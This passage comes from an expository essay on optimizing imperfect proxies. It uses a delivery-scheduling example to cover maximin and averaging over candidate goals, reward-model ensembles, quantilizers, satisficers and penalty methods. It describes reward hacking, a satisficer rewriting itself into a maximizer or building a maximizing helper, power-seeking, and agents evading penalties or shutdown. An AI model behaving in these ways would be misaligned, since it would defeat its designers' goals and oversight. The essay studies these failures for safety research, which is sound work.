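| C | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Maximin chooses plan C, which is worth at least 40 minutes whichever goal is right. If the firm thinks the three goals are equally likely, plan B has the highest weighted average. Plan A, which scores highest on the proxy, ranks last under both rules.

If the list of candidate goals is right, the agent can fully maximize the adjusted score. For maximin, let W(a) be the lowest value of action a under any candidate.

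1. If V is one of the candidates, V(a) is at least W(a) for every action, including actions that nobody has ever taken.
2. So W never overrates an action. Used as a proxy, it has an error of zero or less.
3. When no action's error exceeds a fixed limit, maximizing gives the best guarantee. The agent should therefore take the action with the highest W, and searching through more actions can only raise its guarantee.

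If V is only close to a candidate, say within 5 minutes of it on every plan, the guarantee falls by 5 minutes.

The argument for the conditional-expectation rule also applies to the weighted average if the weights are right. All the caution is built into the goal, so neither rule needs a base distribution γ or treats the 99th percentile of the raw proxy as special.

Maximin can still require a coin toss. If one plan is worth 10 under the first goal and 0 under the second, and another plan is the reverse, tossing a coin to choose between them gives an expected value of 5 under either goal, while each plan alone is worth 0 under one of them. This hedges between goals and is unrelated to staying close to γ. It wouldn't help in the firm's table, because no plan is worth more than 40 under the third goal.

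The average protects the firm less than it may seem to, especially when the true goal has little weight. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and an action's weighted average is 0.9. The action must be worth at least 0.8 under the true goal if that goal has half the weight, but it could be worth nothing if the goal has only a tenth.

Maximin has a different weakness in that its choice depends on where each goal's zero is set. Suppose the firm adds 50 minutes to every plan under the third goal, to count the goodwill that any delivery earns. The differences between plans stay the same under every goal, so the average still favours plan B. But B's worst case rises from 15 to 65, while C's rises only from 40 to 50, because C's lowest score now comes from the second goal. Maximin therefore switches from C to B. Designers who use maximin have to decide what each goal is measured against.

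### Reading the proxy as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes deriving the candidates from the proxy itself. A designer writes a proxy with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour there. The proxy is therefore evidence about V in those situations but provides little information about V in others.

In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her test maps contain grass and dirt but no lava, so her proxy doesn't cover lava. A robot that follows the proxy literally will drive straight through any lava in its way.

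The method assumes that a designer whose true goal is V picks a proxy with probability proportional to exp(κA), where A is the average V that a robot following that proxy would get on the test maps. A higher κ means a more careful designer. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem to infer V from the proxy.

Suppose κ is 1 and Alice could have written only two proxies, one that penalizes grass and one that ignores it. If she cares about grass, the behaviour that results is worth 5 to her under the first proxy and 3 under the second. If she doesn't, it is worth 4 and 5. She would then write the grass penalty 88% of the time if she cares about grass and 27% of the time if she doesn't, so a robot that began by thinking the two equally likely and sees the penalty should be 77% sure that she cares. The robot learns nothing about lava, because every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour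 on maps without any.

Suppose the robot's estimate is that crossing a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and that crossing also saves time worth 3. The average total is 3, so a robot that plans with the average crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with an average over goals is the same as planning with the mean goal, which discards the uncertainty that the method is meant to preserve. They use the worst case instead, which is −7 here, so the robot goes around the lava.

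Maximin depends on where each reward's zero point is set, so they also had to choose one for their planner. They tried measuring rewards against the starting position, typical behaviour on the test maps, and the other available routes. Typical behaviour worked best, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

In the experiments, the test maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each new map was lava. The robot avoided lava reliably when it had a sensor reading that distinguished lava from other terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector. It still did much better than the literal robot when Alice's proxy was a simple function of those measurements. All methods did considerably worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

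The worst-case robot would refuse a pot of gold for the same reason it refuses lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of V. If the robot saw terrain only as colour values and considered only goals that are linear in them, probably none of its candidate goals would be a reasonable approximation.

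A designer can supply more evidence by writing a separate proxy for each test environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these proxies as independent evidence about the same V, so a candidate must account for all of them. The firm could write one score for city rounds and another for country rounds instead of finding one formula that suits both. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a designer who forgets about lava when writing one proxy will probably forget about it when writing the others.

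### A pessimist with a mentor

The candidates of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, are models of the whole world, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights as it learns. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95%, and follows the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of a penalty.)

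Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person. The agent lets the mentor make the next decision when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model has some positive prior weight w. They then prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first.

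1. Take any such event, and imagine a twin of the true model that agrees with it until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever.
2. Until the event happens, the two models fit the evidence equally well. The twin's weight therefore stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight.
3. The models that the agent ignores hold less than 1 − β of its belief between them. As long as the twin's weight is above 1 − β, the agent must take it into account. Causing the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.
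4. Evidence seldom counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

Together these steps limit the probability that the agent is the first to cause the event to (1 − β)/(c·w).

The event only has to be simple enough for the models in the agent's class to detect, so nobody has to describe it in advance. But the bound requires extreme pessimism when the true model starts with little weight. If w is 1% and c is 10%, the agent needs a β of 99.999% to keep the risk below 1%, and a β of 95% guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the evidence raises w. If w rose to 50%, a β of 99.95% would be enough.

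The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also improve on the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. These results hold only in the long run, and nobody could run the agent as defined with a large class of models. The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster would also avoid unprecedented successes.

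Assuming positive prior weight is the realizability assumption that Demski doubted. Cohen and Hutter answer that the class could contain every world-model that a computer can simulate. That makes the assumption easy to accept, but the calculation becomes impossible.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have tried a rougher version of the same idea. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores.

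Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five models:

- the mean score;
- the lowest score, which is maximin over the five;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes responses the models disagree about.

The ensemble experiments followed Gao and colleagues in using a larger "gold" model as true utility. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were made wrong to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a typical single model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline at high n under the two cautious rules for combining the members' scores. It did decline under the mean when labels were noisy, because one member that badly overrates a response can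 pull the mean up.

The decline was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final score. Using an ensemble therefore allowed a weaker penalty, but didn't make it safe to maximize the reward without one.

Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real reward models differ enough for this. The researchers trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again varying the seed. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they diverged once the researchers selected strongly for high scores, particularly those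 built from different language models.

Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries of online posts with ordinary ones. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared an original model, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. Maximin, which uses the lowest score in the ensemble, generally did worse than the alternatives, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' noisy-label results, which supported maximin. The two studies differ in several ways. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences collected from people instead of labels from a gold model.

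Their more important finding is that the members share errors. When they trained a chatbot on an ensemble's scores, the proportion of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and omitted numbers. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither the lowest score nor the disagreement between members indicated a problem.

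Simple arithmetic shows how much this limits an ensemble. Suppose each of k members has an error with a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training carry over to true utility when the proxy is close to it under the base model. It also derives a rate at which the average of an ensemble converges on true utility, though this convergence can happen only if the members' errors cancel.

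Measuring the disagreement doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals the part of the error specific to each judge but not the part they share. It also cites a result that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail at once. For example, three judges could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two judges' errors, and all be wrong together either a quarter of the time or never.

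Using models from different developers should help, but may not be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four small language models from four developers judged the solutions that another model wrote to school mathematics problems, and that model was rewarded with the average of their judgements. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment tested only averaging, so it doesn't show whether the lowest of the four scores would have been more reliable.

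*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the worst-case rule into DPO by training several models and using the lowest reward that any of them implies. The method treats each model as an independent estimate of the true reward, an assumption that Eisenstein and colleagues' results cast doubt on for larger errors.

### When the proxy leaves something out

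Sometimes designers can't list complete goals but know that their proxy covers only part of what they want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. The world has several features, such as revenue or safety, and V rises with each of them. The proxy rises with some features and doesn't depend on the rest. Resources are limited, so the agent can't raise every feature indefinitely, and each feature has a lowest possible level.

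If the agent settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy ignores must be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy's value.

One example is a website that recommends content. V is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these features can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with little revenue or engagement, no feature can fall below zero, and the agent shifts resources evenly.

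| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

V rises at first because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. It falls later because each extra point of revenue or engagement reduces the other two quantities by more than the last. To gain the last 8% of the proxy score, the site gives up more than a fifth of the V it could have had.

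Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes V below any level you choose, provided that some ignored feature can fall low enough. They assume that, for any level of V, the states that reach it within the resource limit form a compact set, setting aside the features' lowest levels. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or brings V below that level. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions guarantee this.

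#### A philosophical critique

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition because the harm depends on how far the ignored features can fall. In his example, V is x + y, the proxy is x, x and y cannot be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximizing the proxy makes x about 4.25 and y 0. The model meets the compactness condition wherever the world starts, but V drops from 6 to 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, and rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if both start at 2.

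Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any V with a lower bound. Squeezing V into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change which states are better, and the proxy still leads to the same poor state, but the theorem no longer applies.

He proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, in every state that maximizes V, some ignored feature is above its lowest level, so maximizing the proxy never produces the best state. Under Actual Balance, some ignored feature is above its lowest level today, and every achievable state with that feature at its lowest is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy is therefore worse than doing nothing.

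Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but designers can often judge whether it holds. The firm doesn't need to know its whole utility function to see that a service with no regard for drivers' safety would be worse than the present one, however fast it was.

Harm can occur even when this condition isn't met. The website example doesn't meet it, because a site with no diversity could still reach a V of 17.3, above the starting value of 16, by dividing its resources among the other three features. Optimizing the proxy still lowers V to 14.1, because it removes both diversity and well-being. Comparing the starting state with states where all the ignored features are at their lowest would cover this case.

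As Neth acknowledges, these results describe where optimization ends, not when V starts to fall. So they give the agent a reason to stop short of the maximum, but it can't use them to decide whether to stop at the 90th percentile or the 99th.

#### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy regularly. If the agent never wastes resources, and people always give it the features where one more unit of resources would add the most to V, small steps reliably improve V. If the agent can also hold all other features fixed, a proxy that pairs the most and least valuable features at each stage eventually leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that people who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy.

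### When an average is enough

Armstrong's case for maximizing expected utility is most convincing for omissions like these. He argues that averaging is enough if returns diminish and designers know what kind of thing is missing.

Suppose the website's designers know that the proxy omits either diversity or well-being, but not which. They give each possibility a probability of one half, so the average goal counts revenue and engagement fully and the other two at half weight. The agent then sets revenue and engagement at 6.3 and the others at 3.2. V is 15.8 whichever feature was omitted, compared with 14.1 for the raw proxy and 17.3 for an agent that knew which one it was. Maximin gives the same mix, so being cautious about the goal doesn't lower V here.

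Diminishing returns stop the agent from going to extremes. Suppose only one feature is missing, and it has a 30% chance of mattering three times as much as revenue, so its average weight is 0.9. Under the website's resource limit, the agent sets it at 5.4 and the two known features at 6.0 each. If every point of every feature used the same amount of the resource, the agent would put nothing into the missing feature, because 0.9 is less than 1. It would then lose two-thirds of the possible value whenever the feature turned out to matter.

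The list must also include a goal that values whatever the proxy omits. If nobody thought of well-being, its weight is zero, and the agent will drive it to its lowest level as thoroughly as before. General knowledge can help a little. Even while averaging, the lava robot would have gone around if it had believed that unfamiliar terrain is bad 60% of the time, neutral 30% and good 10%, because the expected loss of 5 exceeds the 3 it saves by crossing. But someone has to supply those percentages, which determine what the agent does.

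### Too few candidates, or too many

The firm's three goals left out repeat customers. Suppose plan C makes deliveries at five in the morning, and a goal that includes repeat customers values the four plans at 50, 60, −100 and 35 minutes. If this is the true goal, maximin over the original three selects plan C, which is worth at least 40 minutes under each of them but −100 under the true goal. Averaging selects plan B, which is still worth 60 minutes, but that is luck. Neth points out more generally that even a set of proxies can miss a feature if nobody can measure it.

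With the fourth goal on the list, maximin chooses plan D, and an equal average still chooses B. If the firm keeps adding goals to be safe, it will eventually include one under which any van journey does more harm than good, and the maximin choice will be to leave the vans parked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the same result for their model, where the maximin choice is to switch the agent off immediately if it might destroy any amount of an ignored feature for a tiny gain in the proxy.

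Far-fetched goals affect an average less, as long as they have little weight. A goal with a 1% probability that values plan B at −200 minutes lowers B's average by less than 3 minutes. But if designers have no idea which goals are likely, averaging over a broad list gives them no guidance either. They could add the exact opposite of every goal with the same weight, and every action would then average zero.

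Cohen and Hutter compromise by using a parameter, β, to exclude the least likely candidates, then taking the worst case among the rest. Designers still have to choose β, and a candidate may have a small weight either because it is far-fetched or because nobody gave it much thought.

The agent can also shorten the list by asking the designer questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions, guided by what the robot is still unsure of, will be key to dealing with badly specified goals. With the original three goals, the firm averages 55 minutes by choosing plan B. If it first found out which goal was right, it would choose A, B or C accordingly and average 67, so an answer is worth up to 12 minutes a day.

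## Knowing how much is enough

The firm may never settle which of its candidate goals is right, but it may know how much time it needs to save. Suppose a plan that saves 75 minutes gets every van back before the depot closes, and further savings are worth little. The program loses almost nothing by ignoring plans that score 150 minutes, many of which may be mistakes, so it has a reason to stop short of the maximum even if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. It still has to choose among the plans that save enough.

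### Satisficing and its tie-breaker

Satisficing means taking an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon described this kind of choice in the 1950s.

If the program accepts any plan that scores at least 75, it also accepts the mountain road, which scores higher. Its safety depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it picks the one with the highest score, it is a maximizer. If it takes the first one it finds, the result depends on the search order. If it draws plans at random from γ until one qualifies, it is a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a plan drawn from γ scores at least 75.

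In Armstrong's example, a satisficer can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and stop, turn itself into a maximizer, or send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these meet the target. The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify what the minimum required is, even though people picture a satisficer doing only that.

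"Enough" can also apply either to the average score or to the score in each outcome. An agent that wants an average of at least 9 paperclips will accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹, because the average is 10. If its designers instead cap the score at 9 before averaging, that gamble is worth almost nothing. But an agent that maximizes the average capped score has a reason to keep checking that it has 9 paperclips, since each check makes it slightly more certain.

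### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may be as dangerous as a maximizer.

1. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Unless others punish maximizers, the expected score is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge.
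2. If the satisficer has some strategy that reaches its target, a maximizer in its place would reach the target too.
3. Becoming a maximizer is therefore one way to meet the target. If rewriting its code is easy and the strategy is complicated, it is also the simpler way.

The argument shows that a satisficer would be willing to become a maximizer, but not that it would prefer to. One commenter objected that an agent that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. Another commenter gave a case where a satisficer does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, which she can turn down to get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so Sally expects an average of 8.5 and misses her target. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and average 9, which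 meets her target, so she rewrites herself as one.

Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing her whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. She would then turn down the 9 paperclips, just as a maximizer would. Armstrong concluded that satisficers who plan this way would often behave like maximizers anyway. Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer could build a maximizing helper instead of rewriting itself, and that the helper might keep working after the target is met.

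One reader suggested an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11. It would refuse to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range. Armstrong replied that this was just another bounded utility function, which is true, but the upper limit does remove the shortcut in his argument.

### A share of the score, or a share of the probability

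As an alternative to the quantilizer, Armstrong later proposed choosing among all actions whose scores are within n% of the best. A quantilizer keeps a fixed share of γ's probability, but this rule keeps every action in that range, whether that is half of the actions or one in a million.

Variations on the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely plans show the difference. Ordinary plans score 0.5 and good plans score 0.9, and the true utility of both equals their score. Faulty plans have a true utility of −1. The table gives the average true utility when the agent picks at random from the plans that each rule keeps.

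| Plans | Top 10% of the probability | Within 10% of the best score | Within 10%, after capping scores at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary, 90 good, 10 faulty that score 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 900 ordinary, 90 good, 10 faulty that score 10 | 0.71 | −1.00 | 0.71 |
| 980 ordinary, 20 good | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the third row, good plans are rare, and the quantilizer fills its pool with 80 ordinary ones, which Armstrong's rule avoids. In the second row, the faulty plans score so high that no sound plan comes within 10% of them, so his rule keeps only disasters. He expected the rule to admit fewer mediocre actions but to end up more easily with only harmful ones.

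The rule also depends on where the score's zero is. If the firm adds 9 to every score in the first row, the quantilizer's pool stays the same, but all 1,000 plans come within 10% of the best, so an agent following the rule just imitates the dispatchers.

Armstrong's other proposal deals with the second row. Designers cap the score at a level they know to be enough and make sure that some plainly safe plan reaches it. In his example, an agent gets a utility of 1 for making one paperclip and nothing extra for making more. The designers leave it steel, equipment for melting and stretching it, and mechanical arms. They are confident that a person could make a paperclip with these, so they know that the best possible score is 1 and that a safe plan comes close to it. The agent then picks at random among plans within n% of the cap. With this tolerance, it also doesn't have to keep checking its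 paperclip.

Taylor's guarantee carries over to this proposal, with q replaced by s, the total probability under γ of the plans that the agent accepts. If t is the lowest capped score among those plans, and ε limits the capped score's average overrating, the agent's average true utility is at least

t − ε/s.

In the second row, t is 0.9, s is 10% and ε is 0.019, so the guarantee is 0.71. Without the cap, ε would be 0.11, because an error of 11 on each faulty plan would count in full.

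Designers can't work out s just from knowing that one safe plan exists. Armstrong reasoned that a safe plan probably has many similar plans that are also safe. That seems plausible for bending wire, but a harmful plan can have many harmful variants too. A member of the SatisfIA project, which studies agents that don't maximize, objected to picking at random because unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. The member argued that the agent should instead use its freedom to look for a safe way.

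### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. SatisfIA's agents receive an aspiration, a range of acceptable values for the expected total of some measured quantity. The quantity can be one where too much is as bad as too little, such as a patient's weight or the global mean temperature.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, describe the simplest version, where the range is a single number. Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. It then repeats these steps.

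1. For each available action, set an aspiration for what to achieve if it takes that action. This is the current aspiration if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. Pick one action whose aspiration is at or below the current one, and another whose aspiration is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their average equal the current aspiration.
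4. After seeing the result, set a new aspiration at the same relative position in the new state's range as the old one had in the action's range.

#### A two-step example

Their example is a household robot that shops for apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-in-three chance of arriving before closing time, or stay home. At the market it buys either three apples or six. On average, it can therefore get 3 to 6 apples if it walks, 2 to 4 if it takes the bus, and none if it stays home.

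Suppose the aspiration is 3.5 apples. Walking and the bus can both achieve this, so the robot may use either.

The agent's aspiration of 3.5 apples is three-quarters of the way from 2 to 4, the lowest and highest averages it can get by taking the bus. If it reaches the market, its new aspiration is three-quarters of the way from 3 to 6, which is 5.25. It then buys six apples with a probability of 75% and three otherwise. Since the bus arrives two times out of three, the agent averages 3.5 apples overall.

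If it walks, it reaches the market with an aspiration of 3.5 and buys six apples with a probability of one in six.

| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0% | 83% | 17% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Take the bus | 33% | 17% | 50% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Get as many as possible 58% of the time, otherwise none | 42% | 0% | 58% | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The last method also meets the aspiration, but Heitzig, Dima and Fischer warn that it would be catastrophic in general. For example, an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate could hit the right average temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm lets the agent choose intermediate actions instead, although meeting the aspiration does not require this.

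#### What the algorithm guarantees

If the agent's model of the world is correct and the original aspiration is achievable, the expected total equals the aspiration. The proof starts at the last decision and works backwards.

1. The random choice in step 3 has the right average, because the agent sets the probabilities to make it so.
2. The lowest expected total after an action is the average, over the states that may follow, of the change on the way there plus the lowest total from there. The same holds for the highest. A point three-quarters of the way along each of the later ranges therefore averages out to a point three-quarters of the way along the action's range, so step 4 preserves the average too.

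The guarantee covers the measured quantity, not true utility. If the map's blank field makes the mountain road look 200 minutes faster, the program will count those minutes as real savings. It will still use the road less than a maximizer would. With an aspiration of 75 and a second plan that scores 70, it could take the road at most about one day in 26, because taking it more often would raise the average score above 75. If the second plan scored 0, the program could take the road up to three days in eight.

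#### Several quantities at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities. An aspiration is then a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit in total for at most one euro each. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

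The set of achievable combinations can have a complicated shape, so the agent tracks a simpler shape inside it. With two quantities, it finds three reference policies whose expected totals form a triangle that overlaps the aspiration set. It also calculates these policies' expected totals from each later state and action, which gives a triangle for each. The agent shifts the aspiration set into an action's triangle, shrinking it if it doesn't fit, and then mixes actions so that the average stays inside the original set. With d quantities, it needs d + 1 reference policies. In simulations with up to eight quantities, it found them after fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, although the researchers could not prove an upper limit.

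The agent chooses one action in the mixture freely from everything available, and the others compensate for it. It gives the free choice as much probability as the aspiration allows. Shrinking the set of acceptable outcomes lets the agent give the free choice more probability now but leaves fewer acceptable outcomes later, so the researchers suggest shrinking the set gradually as the task proceeds.

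The quantities can also be the probabilities of particular events. The firm could ask for at least a 95% chance that every parcel arrives on time and at most a 0.1% chance of an accident. This limits accidents directly if the program's model predicts them well, but it doesn't limit events that nobody listed.

When there is one quantity and the top of the range is the highest achievable total, the agent starts out as a satisficer. It can become more restrained later, because the range shrinks and its top may fall below the highest total still possible. Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) note in *Informal introduction* that an agent might still cause others to maximize something, and that a rule against this is beyond the project's current scope.

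### Choosing among the ways to reach a target

Safety criteria can guide the free choice in the mixture. One such criterion is to reduce the variance of the total, which would make the apple robot walk. Dima and colleagues suggest two criteria that concern safety more directly.

- The agent can stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people. They measure the distance by KL divergence, so the default policy has the role that γ has elsewhere.
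- The agent can avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether deliberately or through a fault. They call this a state's disordering potential and measure it by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the most erratic behaviour available from there.

If the effects of actions are certain, the formula for disordering potential gives the natural logarithm of the number of action sequences still available. A state that offers two choices followed by three has six sequences and a potential of 1.8. With 1,000 sequences, the potential would be 6.9. The formula counts two actions as two possibilities even if they do the same thing, so relabelling the options can change the result.

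The researchers choose actions at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as an action's combined penalty rises. They advise against just taking the action that looks best on these criteria, because that would be maximization again, with the same risk of exploiting errors. They add that choosing at random among adequate actions may itself provide some safety, as it does for a quantilizer.

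All this relies on the hypothesis, which Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues state, that some useful safety criteria have little to do with particular human values. In 2024 they described the project as exploratory and without clear conclusions. The algorithm also assumes a finite world whose state the agent can fully see and whose dynamics it knows.

In a related dispute, the alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that satisficers tend to seek power, roughly because an agent that keeps many options open has more ways to reach a goal. A SatisfIA researcher replied that such counting arguments seem to depend on the agent picking at random among the policies that qualify, which the SatisfIA agent doesn't do. The reply is fair, but it means that the safety criteria must identify power reliably.

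### Charging for time, side effects and power

Designers can instead subtract a penalty from the score and let the agent maximize the difference. This works if harmful plans reliably get larger penalties than harmless ones.

In 2019, Linda Linsefors proposed penalizing an agent for the time it takes. The agent has a bounded utility U, which depends on the state of the world at a time T that the agent chooses. It maximizes U(T) − λT, where λ is the penalty per hour, so it stops once further work would add less than λ per hour.

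Suppose the program's utility is the share of parcels delivered, which after T hours is 1 − exp(−T/2), and λ is 0.05. The agent stops after 4.6 hours with 90% delivered, for a net score of 0.67. It would never work for longer than 20 hours, because the penalty for time would then exceed the utility of delivering every parcel.

The method relies on harmful plans taking longer, which isn't true of speeding. If reckless driving doubles the rate of delivery, the agent stops after 3 hours with 95% delivered and a net score of 0.80, so the penalty gives it an extra reason to speed. Linsefors acknowledged that the method does little about side effects that designers haven't tried to specify. The method also needs a rule for what happens after T. An agent that is unsure whether T has passed keeps working as if it hasn't, because only the cases where it hasn't affect its score, and its behaviour grows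 stranger as those cases become less likely. She therefore suggested also rewarding the agent for being switched off by T.

She preferred physical time to processor time because an agent can't escape physical time by delegating. *On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019) discusses similar loopholes in penalties on computation and energy. A very capable system might move its thinking to a medium where it doesn't count as computation, or invent a computer that uses almost no energy. The post argues that inventing these would take enormous resources, which the penalty would still count.

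Penalties on side effects rely on harmful plans changing more of the world than safe ones. But if a driver leaves one parcel of insulin at the depot, almost nothing changes except that a patient doesn't get it. Linsefors thought it almost impossible to measure impact without reference to human values, because the world can change in too many ways.

A penalty on gaining power works only against harmful plans that increase what the agent could do later. The worst plans, in which an agent takes resources or prevents people from switching it off, may be of this kind. But speeding through a village is harmful and leaves the agent no more powerful than before.

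The same measures can serve as safety criteria for an agent with an aspiration, and they may be more useful for it than for a maximizer. For a maximizer, a high enough score can outweigh a penalty. If the mountain road scores 200 and carries a penalty of 50, a maximizer still prefers it to a plan that scores 75 with no penalty. An agent that only needs 75 gains nothing from the extra 125 minutes, so even a small penalty can be enough for it to reject the road.

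### Which percentile a target implies

A target fixes a score, and γ determines its percentile. If the dispatchers' plans score 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20, a target of 75 is at the 77th percentile. The 99th-percentile plan scores about 107, so a firm that needs only 75 would take on extra risk for 32 minutes it has little use for. If the dispatchers improved until their average plan scored 75, the same target would be at the 50th percentile.

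Whether that percentile is reasonable depends on how many of the plans around it are safe. In the earlier example where 1% of plans were badly mapped, nearly all plans scoring 2 were ordinary, but hardly any scoring 5 were. A firm that needs a score of 2 can aim for it directly, unless one bad plan in 200 is too many. A firm that thinks it needs a score of 5 should accept less or find another proxy.

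Designers who lack these figures can at least ask whether anyone knows an ordinary way to reach the target, as Armstrong's paperclip designers did. If the dispatchers can explain how a plan might save 75 minutes, many sound plans probably have similar scores. A plan that scores 150 is more likely to depend on an error in the map if none of the dispatchers can see how to save that many minutes.

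## When one choice becomes many

The delivery program has so far picked one plan each morning. Suppose it instead makes 100 decisions during the day, such as which van takes which parcel and which road a driver uses. Each decision could look ordinary even if the day as a whole was unlike any the dispatchers have run.

### A percentile of steps is not a percentile of days

A commenter replying to Altair pointed out that taking a 99th-percentile action 100 times is not the same as taking a 99th-percentile policy. Suppose the dispatchers make their 100 decisions independently, each decision's score follows the same normal distribution, and the day's score is the sum. The best 1% of days then score at least 2.33 standard deviations above the average day. An agent can reach that level by taking only a 59th-percentile action each time, because 100 small advantages add up faster than chance variation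 does. If it takes a 99th-percentile action each time, it ends up 23 standard deviations above the average day, a score the dispatchers would match less than once in 10¹¹⁹ days.

Density ratios multiply across steps. If the agent draws each of 100 decisions from the top 1%, its whole sequence can be 100¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under γ. The ratio is only 100 if it instead makes one draw from the top 1% of whole days. The table shows how this changes the earlier guarantees, with scores and errors measured over the whole day.

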